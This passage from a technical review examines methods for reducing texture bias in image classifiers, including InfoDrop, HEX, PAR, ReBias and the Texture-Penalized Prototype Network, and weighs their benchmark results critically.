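The size of the largest gain, from photographs to sketches, is uncertain. The accuracies above differ by 14.76 points, but the paper's main results list the improvement as 6.09 points. The other listed improvements match the differences in accuracy to within about 0.1 points. The larger figure looks more plausible, because ResNet-50 gained 17.6 points on the same pair of domains in a separate experiment.

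The benefit depends heavily on the training domain. Using the larger figure, the average gain on unfamiliar domains is 7.7 points after training on photographs or sketches, but only 1.0 after training on art or cartoons. When Shi and colleagues trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, accuracy rose from 70.17% to 76.38% on sketches and by 0.1 to 2.4 points on the others. With AlexNet, InfoDrop also had a higher average accuracy across the four domains than the penalty method for which Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch.

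It is less clear that these gains come from ignoring texture. Most repetitive patches in sketches are blank paper, yet InfoDrop improved a sketch-trained network's accuracy on photographs by 11.9 points. For training on photographs, Shi and colleagues used T = 0.03, a temperature so low that it mainly removes areas of solid colour or very faint texture. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the network relying less on plain backgrounds.

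The choice of settings also adds some doubt. T was 0.01 for art and cartoons, 0.03 for photographs and 1.0 for sketches. Shi and colleagues chose settings by validation accuracy, and the PACS validation images came from the training domains. Accuracy on those images was already between 96% and 100%, so it was hard to tell good settings from bad ones.

### Comparison with pretraining on stylized images

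Shi and colleagues also compared InfoDrop with a ResNet-50 pretrained on both ImageNet and SIN. The InfoDrop network had only ImageNet pretraining. All the networks then trained on PACS photographs, and these are their accuracies on the other three domains:

| Method | Art (%) | Cartoons (%) | Sketches (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining | 73.68 | 34.34 | 36.73 | 48.3 |
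| ImageNet and SIN pretraining | 72.80 | 40.04 | 58.70 | 57.2 |
| ImageNet and SIN, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 74.51 | 38.38 | 42.61 | 51.8 |
| InfoDrop | 74.07 | 41.40 | 54.31 | 56.6 |

InfoDrop comes within a point of stylized pretraining on average, without using any stylized images. It does slightly better on art and cartoons but 4.4 points worse on sketches. Shi and colleagues suggest that stylized pretraining does better there because Stylized-ImageNet includes sketch-like pictures.

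Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs cut SIN's gain on sketches from 22.0 points to 5.9. InfoDrop training also ends with fine-tuning on clean images, and it kept a gain of 17.6 points. But the two fine-tuning steps used different datasets, so these results don't establish which method's gain better survives fine-tuning. The comparison also omits the networks' ImageNet accuracy, so it's unclear which method loses less accuracy on ordinary photographs.

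### Learning new classes from a few examples

In few-shot classification, a network must recognize classes absent from its training data from only a few labelled examples of each. Shi and colleagues used five new classes at a time, with one or five examples per class. They added InfoDrop to ProtoNet, a method that averages the features of each class's examples and assigns an image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's own features.

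InfoDrop improved accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some used bird species, some used a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest trained on that subset and tested on birds. The exception was a one-example test of the last kind, where accuracy fell from 39.36% to 37.11%.

With five examples, InfoDrop's gains fell from 2.4–3.8 points to 0.4–0.5 points when the baseline also used ordinary data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). The smaller gains could easily be due to chance, since the reported uncertainty in related tests on birds was 0.7 to 0.9 points. Some of InfoDrop's benefit here seems to be general protection against overfitting, which augmentation also provides.

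### Better resistance to noise, worse resistance to blur

For the corruption tests, Shi and colleagues used Caltech-256, which has 30,607 photographs in 257 categories. They applied InfoDrop only to the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was 82.98% with ordinary training and 83.14% with InfoDrop. They then tested 18 corruptions, which fall into four groups:

| Corruptions | Ordinary training (mean accuracy, %) | InfoDrop (mean accuracy, %) | Change |
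|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of noise | 61.3 | 64.7 | +3.4 |
| Four kinds of blur | 70.6 | 67.5 | −3.1 |
| Snow, frost, fog and brightness | 68.7 | 70.4 | +1.7 |
| Six others, including JPEG compression and contrast | 78.1 | 77.9 | −0.3 |

The opposite results for noise and blur fit what InfoDrop does in training. Noise scrambles fine texture but leaves large outlines visible, so a network that depends less on fine texture should lose less accuracy under it. Blur softens edges and corners. InfoDrop mostly leaves these in place, and the network presumably comes to rely on them. Accuracy also fell under reduced contrast, which weakens edges, and under elastic distortion, which bends them.

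The noise result could also arise because any form of dropout gets a network used to unreliable activations. Shi and colleagues did not include ordinary dropout in this experiment, so its results cannot separate the two possible causes.

InfoDrop improved accuracy on 12 of the 18 corruptions, but the average gain was only 0.35 points because losses on blur nearly canceled the gains on noise. When Shi and colleagues added InfoDrop to adversarial training, the average change was −0.13 points. Clean accuracy fell from 79.69% to 78.59%. They call the improvement "universal", which overstates the results in both cases.

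The strength of the corruptions is also unclear, because the main results give severity 1, the mildest, while the appendix gives severity 5. Severity 1 seems more likely, since Gaussian blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only about four points.

### Adversarial attacks

InfoDrop gave a small amount of protection against weak adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Shi and colleagues used projected gradient descent with 20 steps:

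| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training (accuracy, %) | InfoDrop (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.57 | 94.08 |
| 1/255 | 55.26 | 59.35 |
| 2/255 | 7.99 | 12.41 |
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At 8/255, a common attack strength for this dataset, neither network works. Adversarial training alone gave 42.05% accuracy at this strength, and adding InfoDrop raised it to 43.19%. InfoDrop is therefore no substitute for adversarial training, and the gain of about one point is hard to judge without an error range.

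### Temperature and depth

The temperature experiment is the best evidence that selecting repetitive patches matters, because it includes ordinary dropout. Shi and colleagues trained ProtoNet on the ImageNet subset and tested it on birds with one example per class:

| Temperature T | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No dropout | 35.24 |
| 0.1 | 36.33 |
| 0.5 | 37.50 |
| 1.0 | 37.89 |
| 3.0 | 36.21 |
| Infinite (ordinary dropout) | 35.54 |

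Ordinary dropout raised accuracy by 0.30 points, while InfoDrop at T = 1 raised it by 2.65. Accuracy also rises and falls smoothly around the best temperature, so the gain is less likely to be due to a lucky run. However, this was one task with a four-layer network, and the result may not hold for ImageNet classification with a ResNet-50.

InfoDrop works best in the first few layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on sketches and tested on art, accuracy was 27.34% without InfoDrop and 29.12% with it in the first convolutional layer only. Adding it to the first residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut connection around them) raised accuracy to 31.05%, but accuracy fell to 28.85% with two blocks and 29.28% with three. Shi and colleagues argue that later layers hold more abstract features, so dropping them does more harm. In the slides for the paper, they recommend using InfoDrop on both the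 input image and the feature maps of early layers.

Shi and colleagues also used the temperature to vary how strongly photograph-trained networks relied on shape, which they measured by the networks' errors on shuffled images. As this reliance grew, accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches rose and then fell, and the best level differed between the three domains. They concluded that a network needs some texture to recognize objects well.

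### Results on ImageNet

InfoDrop maintained clean accuracy on Caltech-256 and lowered it by only half a point on CIFAR-10, but both datasets are much smaller than ImageNet. The Caltech-256 networks reached 83% accuracy after just ten epochs, which suggests that they started from pretrained filters. If so, InfoDrop would have had less opportunity to change those filters. Shi and colleagues did not report ImageNet accuracy for InfoDrop or test it on cue-conflict images.

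Kalischek and colleagues did both, because InfoDrop was among the eight methods in their replication. The values after ± are standard deviations between runs:

| Test set (accuracy, %) | Ordinary training | InfoDrop | Stylized images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 73.3 ± 0.2 | 55.9 ± 0.5 |
| Cue-conflict images | 22.2 ± 0.9 | 22.8 ± 0.6 | 53.7 ± 1.4 |
| Sketches | 56.0 ± 1.0 | 56.7 ± 2.0 | 70.2 ± 1.4 |
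| Edge drawings | 22.6 ± 3.3 | 19.0 ± 4.3 | 58.4 ± 3.1 |
| Silhouettes | 47.3 ± 2.4 | 47.8 ± 2.8 | 46.9 ± 2.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 22.7 ± 0.3 | 25.0 ± 0.3 |

InfoDrop avoids the large loss of clean accuracy that comes from training only on stylized images, but it has very little other effect. It raised accuracy on cue-conflict images by only 0.6 points, which hardly justifies even a small loss of clean accuracy.

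The half-point loss on ImageNet looks real, since with ten runs per method it is roughly five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages). The cue-conflict gain is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is weaker. The comparison of InfoDrop with ordinary training over all ten datasets found no sign of an overall difference (p = 0.9).

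These cue-conflict figures measure accuracy, not shape bias, because they leave out how often the network answered with the texture class. InfoDrop could have raised the shape bias without changing accuracy if it reduced texture answers but did not produce more correct shape answers. The results on sketches and edge drawings make a large hidden improvement in shape recognition unlikely.

The edge-drawing results depend heavily on the choice of epoch. InfoDrop's accuracy was 31.7% when Kalischek and colleagues picked the epoch with the best test score, but 19.0% when they picked the one with the best score on ordinary validation images. The lower figure is fairer, because someone using the network on new kinds of images would not know its test score in advance.

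For ImageNet classifiers, this evidence matters more than the gains on PACS, but it does not completely rule out a benefit. The effect depends strongly on r₀ and T, which Shi and colleagues tuned separately for each task, so better settings for ImageNet might exist.

### Textures that look informative and shapes that do not

Self-information identifies repetition, which is only an approximate sign of texture. Shi and colleagues note that a cat's stripes and eyes get higher values than its hair. They consider stripes an important characteristic of the animal, but stripes are also a surface pattern, so a network that identifies tigers by their stripes would still rely on texture after InfoDrop training.

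High-contrast, irregular textures raise the same problem. If each patch of leopard spots lies at squared distance 8 from its 48 neighbours, it gets the same score as the edge patch in the earlier example. The size of the pattern matters too. ResNet's first layer uses a 7 × 7 window that moves two pixels at a time, so a neighbourhood with R = 3 is 19 pixels wide. A texture that repeats every 30 pixels would not look repetitive within it.

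Conversely, InfoDrop can remove faint outlines. If the edge in the earlier example had a quarter of the contrast, the squared distance to its neighbours would fall from 8 to 0.5, and S would rise from 1.88 to about 38. At T = 1, a flat patch's drop weight would then be only 1.3 times the edge's, compared with 26 times before, so InfoDrop would remove the edge nearly as often as plain background. Smooth or out-of-focus objects could therefore lose much of their shape.

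Even a sharp outline can be repetitive if it is straight. A patch on a long vertical edge matches the patches above and below it, so it has seven matches in its neighbourhood, counting itself. If the other 42 patches are at squared distance 8, S is about 7.8, and the patch's drop weight at T = 1 is about four times that of the edge patch with a single match. The method is therefore more likely to keep activations at corners and small details than along long, straight contours.

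These weaknesses may help explain the small effect on cue-conflict images. Wrinkled elephant skin has plenty of contrast and does not repeat exactly, so InfoDrop may leave much of it in place during training.

### Other ways to choose what to drop

Later selective dropout methods use different criteria and mainly aim to prevent overfitting. The survey *Avoiding Overfitting* (2022) describes TargetDrop, which removes the regions of a channel that contribute most to telling the classes apart. It builds on DropBlock, which drops whole regions at random, and gave better results than DropBlock. TargetDrop would remove a tiger's stripes if the network depended on them, whereas InfoDrop would probably keep them. TargetDrop would also remove an object's outline if that were the strongest cue, so it does not favour shape over texture.

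AutoDrop, also in the survey, uses a controller to learn a drop pattern for each layer. The learned patterns improved results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and transferred between datasets. This shows that the pattern of dropout can affect clean accuracy. But because texture helps to classify ordinary photographs, there is no particular reason to expect a pattern chosen for accuracy to suppress it.

*Rate-In* (2024) also uses information to control dropout, but its purpose is to estimate how uncertain a trained network is. In its measurements on ImageNet photographs, dropout rates of only 0.05 to 0.15 in early layers caused a 50% loss of information. InfoDrop also removes activations from early layers, often at much higher rates. This may do little harm because a repetitive patch's neighbours carry nearly the same information.

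Shi and colleagues tested InfoDrop only on CNNs, and it would need changes for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In a CNN, InfoDrop compares neighbouring patches that are only a pixel or two apart, so fine texture can match itself. Standard vision transformers use patches that do not overlap, often 16 pixels wide, so the same texture would have to line up after a shift of that size to count as repetitive. Comparing each patch's overall statistics, such as its average colour and contrast, would probably suit transformers better than comparing individual pixels.

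## Losses that penalize local and high-frequency features

Informative Dropout finds texture with a fixed rule about repetition, while other methods train a second predictor to find it. The second predictor receives only texture as input, and the main network learns features that are of little use to that predictor. If fur alone is enough to predict "cat", the second predictor will learn to use it, and the loss then penalizes the main network for features that encode fur.

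In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) say that an ideal texture predictor would capture all the texture in an image and nothing about shape. If the predictor misses some texture, the main network can keep using that texture without penalty. If it captures some shape, the main network loses part of its shape information too. They don't expect any real predictor to meet both conditions, but the conditions are useful for comparing the methods.

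### Gradient reversal

Several of these methods use gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced for a different problem. They had labelled images from one domain, such as synthetic pictures, and unlabelled images from another, such as photographs, and they wanted features that would work for both. Their network has a feature extractor with parameters θ_f, a label predictor with parameters θ_y, and a domain classifier with parameters θ_d, which guesses the domain of each image. L_y is the loss of the label predictor, L_d is the loss of the domain classifier, and μ is the learning rate. Each training step makes three updates:

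θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

Only the minus sign in front of λ is unusual. It moves the feature extractor in the direction that raises L_d, while the domain classifier learns to lower L_d.

For example, suppose that for one weight in the feature extractor, ∂L_y/∂θ_f is 0.3 and ∂L_d/∂θ_f is 0.5, with μ = 0.1 and λ = 1. Ordinary training on both losses would change the weight by −0.1 × (0.3 + 0.5) = −0.08. Gradient reversal changes it by −0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +0.02, which slightly increases the label loss. λ controls how much the reversed gradient can increase the label loss in this way.

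A gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, so the rest of training works with standard software. A later paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), instead multiplies the gradient by −1 and weights the domain loss by λ, so λ also scales the domain classifier's own updates.

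To penalize texture, one replaces the domain classifier with a texture-predicting head, a small network attached to the main one. The head's accuracy is worth reporting because it should fall to chance if the penalty has worked completely. Chance accuracy doesn't prove much if the head is weak, though, because the features may still carry texture in a form that later layers can use.

### HEX: projecting out a texture branch

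*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) introduces HEX, which represents texture with an old image statistic, the gray-level co-occurrence matrix. Entry (k, l) counts how often a pixel of brightness k has a neighbour of brightness l in a chosen direction, so 16 brightness levels give 16 × 16 = 256 entries. Striped fabric gives high counts for dark pixels next to light ones, but the matrix does not record where in the image those pairs occur, so it holds very little information about outlines. Plain counting gives no useful gradient, so Wang, He and colleagues built a version with learned thresholds that can be trained with the rest of the network.

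Wang, He and colleagues tested the texture branch on a mixture of four digit datasets that differ in appearance. From the branch's output, a simple classifier identified the source dataset 73.8% of the time (chance is 25%) and the digit 16.1% of the time (chance is 10%). With the output of an ordinary one-layer network, the figures were 68.6% and 44.7%. The branch therefore nearly meets Bahng and colleagues' second condition. Wang, He and colleagues note that HEX slightly lowers accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the branch learns some digit shape and HEX then removes it.

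The removal step is a linear projection. F_A is a matrix of class scores, with one row per image in the batch and one column per class, computed from the main features and the texture features together. F_G contains the scores from the texture features alone, with zeros in place of the main features. HEX trains on

F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A

where I is the identity matrix. This is what remains after a linear regression of F_A on F_G. Take a simplified case with three images and one class, where F_A = (5, 3, 1) and F_G = (2, 1, 0). The regression coefficient is (5 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 2.6, so F_L = (5 − 5.2, 3 − 2.6, 1 − 0) = (−0.2, 0.4, 1). The first image had the highest score before the projection and has the lowest afterwards, because its texture accounted for all of it. At test time, the network drops the texture branch and uses the main features alone.

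The formula is hard to apply to ImageNet because the matrix F_Gᵀ F_G generally has an inverse only if the batch contains at least as many images as there are classes, in this case 1,000. Even with 1,024 images, the projection would remove 1,000 of the 1,024 dimensions in each column of F_A, taking away most of the useful signal along with the texture. Wang, He and colleagues also describe a variant that adds a small number to the diagonal of the matrix so that it has an inverse for any batch size, but they found that estimating this number was slow and sensitive to noise.

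One test of HEX used cartoon faces whose backgrounds were correlated with the facial expression in training but not in testing. As the correlation grew, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and a gradient-reversal variant called ADV stayed relatively stable. Accuracy fell faster when an ordinary one-layer network replaced the co-occurrence branch. The HEX paper's explanation is that the ordinary branch also learned the expression, and that HEX then removed this useful signal.

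HEX gave mixed results on pictures of office objects. Wang, He and colleagues applied it to hand-designed image features, training on two image sources and testing on a third. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.7% on Amazon product pictures but fell from 40.5% to 34.3% on DSLR pictures and from 40.0% to 37.8% on webcam pictures. The researchers suggest that because the DSLR and webcam pictures have similar backgrounds, a network that ignores backgrounds loses a useful cue. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The same trade-off would apply to clean accuracy on ImageNet, where texture is as informative in the test photographs as in the training photographs.

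Training was also unstable, with accuracy sometimes fluctuating widely. The texture branch could also fail to learn anything useful, which reduces HEX to ordinary training. On PACS, Wang, He and colleagues had trouble training the whole of AlexNet with HEX, so they first fine-tuned it normally, then froze the lower layers and used HEX to train only the top classifier. Any gain on PACS therefore comes from reweighting existing features, not from learning new filters that respond to shape. They did not measure clean accuracy on ImageNet.

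### PAR: penalizing predictions from single locations

Patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR) is the method for which Wang, Ge and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch. It has no separate texture branch. A small head h reads the main network's early features at one position at a time and tries to predict the class from that position alone. Its loss averages over all N positions:

L_head = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(g(x)ᵢⱼ), y)

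Here g(x)ᵢⱼ is the list of channel values at position (i, j), y is the correct label and ℓ is cross-entropy. The head minimizes this loss, while the main network minimizes ℓ(f(g(x)), y) − λ L_head, where f is the later layers. Gradient reversal carries out both updates in one pass. The head uses the same weights at every position, so it can recognize a patch of fur anywhere in the image.

PAR defines texture as anything that predicts the class from a very small window, such as the 11-pixel-wide window of a first-layer filter in AlexNet. This definition includes some other features, such as colour, and misses many textures. A fur pattern that takes 15 pixels to recognize does not fit in a single first-layer window, so PAR does not penalize it, and the next layer can still detect it by combining neighbouring positions. The basic head is also a single linear layer, which is much weaker than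 the deep BagNets that classified well from small windows.

Wang, Ge and colleagues tried to address these weaknesses with a three-layer head, a head that reads 3 × 3 positions, and a penalty on the second layer instead of the first. None was consistently better than the basic version.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-50 normally for 250 epochs and then with the penalty for another 150. The test images had altered colours or altered surface patterns, the latter made by filtering out some spatial frequencies:

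| Test images (accuracy, %) | Ordinary training | HEX | PAR | PAR, three-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 87.7 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Negative colours | 62.8 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| Random frequency filter | 43.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Radial frequency filter | 62.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.2 |

PAR improved on ordinary training in all four tests, by 0.4 to 4.0 points, while HEX did slightly worse in all four. Wang, Ge and colleagues also tracked how often the head predicted the correct class from a single position. Its accuracy fell from about 20% before the penalty began to 15% afterwards. Chance is 10%, so roughly half of the local signal that this simple head could detect remained.

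The gains on ImageNet-Sketch are smaller. Starting from an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, five more epochs with PAR raised top-1 accuracy on the sketches from 12.04% to 13.06%, compared with 12.92% for HEX. The network trained with PAR correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the original got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 that the original got right. Some of the changes look like the intended effect of the method. For example, the original AlexNet classified an Afghan hound as a mop, presumably because of its fur, and PAR corrected this. But the network trained with PAR also misclassified three sketches of keyboards as crossword puzzles.

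It is hard to know how much of this one-point gain comes from the penalty, because Wang, Ge and colleagues don't describe a control with five more epochs of ordinary training. The gain is also small compared with the 4.6 points that shape-texture training added on the same sketches, although that result used a ResNet-50.

"Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power" gives no clean ImageNet accuracy for PAR either. It cautions that the penalty may lower accuracy on images like those in the training set when local patterns predict the label, as they do in ImageNet. It describes the effect on unaltered CIFAR-10 images as minimal, but shows this only as a training curve. λ = 1, the setting used for small digit images, was too strong for ImageNet-Sketch and quickly damaged the network unless the learning rate was much lower.

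### Comparing the features with a small-window network

Bahng and colleagues' method, ReBias, uses a whole network with small windows as its texture predictor. *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproducibility study of ReBias, attributes this choice to evidence that CNNs with smaller filters are more biased towards texture. Such a network can capture more complex textures than a linear head on one early layer, so it comes closer to meeting the first of the two conditions. However, its windows, like BagNet's, can also contain parts of an object, so it may be further from meeting the second.

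Instead of reversing a classifier's gradient, ReBias measures statistical dependence directly. If f is the main network and g the small-window network, training solves

min_f { L(f) + λ max_g [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g)] }

L is the classification loss of each network. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, compares which pairs of images get similar outputs from the two networks, and with the right settings it is zero only when their outputs are independent. The inner part trains g to classify well from small windows while keeping its outputs as dependent on f's as possible. The outer part trains f to classify well while making its outputs less dependent on g's. If g gives two animals similar outputs because they have similar fur, the outer part rewards f for giving them different outputs.

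The penalty can go too far, since two photographs of elephants have similar skin and should also get the same label. The classification loss L(f) has to counteract the penalty in such cases. ReBias was tested on a small artificial problem with two input dimensions, where the cues are separated much more cleanly than in any photograph. One cue perfectly predicted the label during training but not in testing, and ReBias raised test accuracy from 55% to 89%.

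### Results on PACS with AlexNet

Shi and colleagues collected PACS results for HEX, PAR and InfoDrop, all with AlexNet. Each network was trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The table has two parts because the results come from two training setups, the second of which uses extra data augmentation, a different data split and a different learning-rate schedule.

| Method (accuracy, %) | Average | Sketches | Photographs | Cartoons | Art |
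|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without extra augmentation** | | | | | |
| Ordinary AlexNet | 67.03 | 54.0 | 87.7 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| HEX | 70.18 | 56.3 | 87.9 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| PAR | 71.30 | 62.6 | 88.6 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| PAR on the second layer | 72.08 | 64.1 | 89.6 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| **With extra augmentation** | | | | | |
| PAR | 73.05 | 61.8 | 90.8 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| PAR on the second layer | 73.54 | 64.6 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
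| InfoDrop | 75.73 | 70.6 | 90.3 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

In the first setup, the HEX penalty adds 3.2 points to the average and the basic PAR penalty adds 4.3. PAR's advantage over HEX comes mainly from sketches, the only domain without colour. This fits PAR's design, because colour is one of the easiest features to read from a single position.

InfoDrop's average is 2.2 points above that of the best version of PAR in the same setup. Most of that lead comes from sketches, where InfoDrop is 6.0 points ahead. Its average is also 8.7 points above that of the ordinary AlexNet, but those two figures are not comparable because they come from different setups. Moving to the second setup, which InfoDrop uses, raised basic PAR by 1.75 points with no change to the method. The augmentation in this setup turns some patches grey, which probably helps with sketches in particular, but no ordinary AlexNet was tested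 with it, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The Texture-Penalized Prototype Network

The Texture-Penalized Prototype Network (TPPN), from September 2026, applies gradient reversal to the last stage of a ResNet-50. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, do not define texture by window size or by a statistic. They give each training image one of four treatments at random: no change, Gaussian blur, speckle noise or colour jitter (random colour changes). A texture head then tries to identify the treatment from the backbone's features. The head learns by ordinary gradient descent, while reversal gives the backbone the update

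θ_backbone ← θ_backbone + α λ_Adv ∂L_Adv/∂θ_backbone

where L_Adv is the head's cross-entropy loss over the four treatments and α is the learning rate. The backbone thus moves towards features from which the head can't tell a blurred image from a noisy or clean one. λ_Adv rises gradually from 0 to 1 so that the penalty does not upset training at the start.

TPPN also replaces the usual classifier with prototypes, which are learned vectors that represent parts of a class in feature space. Each class has five prototypes of 64 numbers each. The network reduces its features to 64 channels, scales every feature vector and prototype to length 1, and takes their dot product at every position. For each prototype, it averages the dot products over the best-matching half of the positions (24 of 49 on a 7 × 7 grid), which leaves out much of the background. A final linear layer turns these averages,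 50 in total for ten classes, into class scores.

The total loss is

L = L_CE + 0.5 L_Pull + 0.75 L_Div + λ_Adv L_Adv

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy on the object classes. L_Pull rewards a close match with the best prototype of the correct class relative to the prototypes of other classes:

L_Pull = −log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))]

where s⁺ is the similarity to that best prototype and the s⁻ are the similarities to prototypes of other classes. L_Div adds up the squared dot products between different prototypes of the same class, so that the five do not all converge on one part. Only L_Adv has anything to do with texture. The other three terms would work equally well with prototypes for elephant skin.

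Training started with a ten-epoch warm-up that adjusted the prototypes and classifier but left the pretrained backbone frozen. It then continued for up to 30 epochs with the backbone unfrozen and the penalty switched on. The training set had 20,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes.

#### What happened to the texture answers

Clean accuracy fell from 99.06% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 98.16% for TPPN, averaged over five runs. This 0.90-point drop nearly doubled the errors on the 1,600 test images, from about 15 to about 29. Because the test has only ten easily distinguished classes and both accuracies are close to 100%, it gives little indication of how much accuracy TPPN would lose on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of which differ mainly in surface details. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues leave full ImageNet to future work.

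The main test uses 450 of the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues, those in which the shape and the texture belong to two different classes among the ten. The last two columns here follow from the published percentages:

| Network | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Neither (%) | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 19.11 | 55.11 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-50 with the penalty only | 19.11 | 48.22 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
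| TPPN without the penalty | 16.22 | 62.76 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| TPPN | 29.82 | 29.73 | 40.5 | 50.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 33.78 | 39.78 | 26.4 | 45.9 |

Shape bias nearly doubles, from 19.11 / (19.11 + 55.11) = 25.7% to 29.82 / (29.82 + 29.73) = 50.1%. But texture answers fall by 25.4 percentage points, while shape answers rise by only 10.7. Errors that match neither cue rise by the other 14.7 points, more than half of the drop in texture answers. The network still misses the shape in seven images out of ten.

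The same is true of the comparison with the vision transformer. TPPN has the higher shape bias, 50.1% against 45.9%, but the transformer recognizes the shape more often. A higher share of the transformer's answers also match the texture, because fewer match neither cue. The comparison is only approximate, since the transformer was trained on all 1,000 classes and its outputs were grouped into ten afterwards.

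Another 300 images combine a familiar texture with a shape from outside the ten classes, so none of the available answers is correct. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 70.3% of these by texture, and TPPN 40.5%. On 300 images with a familiar shape and an unfamiliar texture, shape accuracy was 22.0% for ResNet-50 and 30.1% for TPPN. This second result is probably better evidence of improved shape recognition, because the texture class is not among the possible answers.

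#### Whether the penalty is responsible

Anilkumar Girija and colleagues attribute these results to the penalty working together with the prototypes. Their experiments don't establish this, for three reasons.

Blur, noise and colour changes are not textures like fur or fabric, but using them is reasonable because a network that must produce the same features for sharp and blurred images can't depend on details that blur removes. However, large wrinkles or leopard spots survive moderate blur, so the network can still use them despite the penalty. The treatments are also a standard form of data augmentation, which can raise shape bias without any penalty. Separating the effect of the penalty from that of augmentation would require training a TPPN on the same blurred, noisy and recoloured images with λ_Adv fixed at 0.

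The published version "without the penalty" is the checkpoint from the end of the warm-up, when the backbone was still frozen, so comparing it with the full TPPN does not isolate the penalty's effect. The full TPPN had up to 30 more epochs in which the backbone could adapt to the ten classes, the prototypes and the altered images. Any of these changes could have contributed to the rise in shape accuracy from 16.2% to 29.8%.

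Adding the penalty to an ordinary ResNet-50 tests it more directly, and shape accuracy stayed at 19.11%. Texture answers fell by 6.9 points, and answers matching neither cue rose by the same amount. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues suggest that the penalty may need the prototypes to help with shape, but the gain could also come from training the prototypes and backbone together. They don't report the texture head's final accuracy, so it is unclear whether the backbone learned to hide the treatments.

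Their noise test has a related problem, because speckle noise was one of the four treatments used to train TPPN. With 75% speckle noise added to the cue-conflict images, TPPN reached 48.1% shape accuracy, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 45.8% for the transformer. At 50% noise, the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 40.9%, more than twice its shape accuracy without noise. It could evidently already recognize many of these shapes but followed the texture when it was available. This supports Burgert and colleagues' distinction between preference and reliance.

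### Frequency-based and contrastive losses

Two simpler losses, from September 2025, need no texture head. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, start from the common view that texture lies mostly in an image's high spatial frequencies (fine detail) and shape mostly in its low ones. Their frequency loss compares a layer's response to its input x with its response to a smoothed copy x′. To make x′, the layer applies a Fourier transform, multiplies the result by

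G(u, v) = exp(−((u − u_c)² + (v − v_c)²) / 2σ²)

and transforms it back. The point (u_c, v_c) is the lowest frequency, so the mask keeps coarse structure and fades out fine detail. The loss is

L = L_CE + λ · MSE(Conv(x), Conv(x′))

where Conv is the convolution and MSE is the mean squared difference. Ranabhat and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and applied the loss to the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18.

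Because a convolution is linear, Conv(x) − Conv(x′) equals the filters' response to x − x′, the detail that smoothing removed. The loss therefore penalizes any response to fine detail, including the fine detail in a sharp outline. The network can also lower the loss without becoming less sensitive to texture, by shrinking its filter weights. Halving all the weights in a filter cuts its penalty to a quarter, and the batch normalization that follows each convolution in a ResNet restores the output's original scale.

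Their second method adds a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. For image i it is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [exp(f_i·f_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(f_i·f_a/τ)]

P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same label, f is a feature vector scaled to length 1, and τ is a temperature. The full loss is L_CE + α Σ L_i, where α sets the weight of the contrastive part.

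Nothing in this formula favours shape. Ranabhat and colleagues argue that shape varies less within a class than texture does, which is plausible for cars but less so for elephants. They acknowledge that the network could use shared backgrounds instead. Kim and colleagues give a better reason to expect an effect. They argue that contrastive learning aligns an image's features across changes in texture such as blurring. But that requires training on blurred copies, and Ranabhat and colleagues used only random crops and horizontal flips.

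They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the test images. For comparison they included a push-pull network, which changes the convolutional layer itself:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Frequency loss | Contrastive loss | Push-pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.82 | 84.23 | 86.19 | 82.63 |
| All corruptions | 68.33 | 68.60 | 69.13 | 70.31 |
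| Four kinds of noise | 51.53 | 49.62 | 51.13 | 65.5 |
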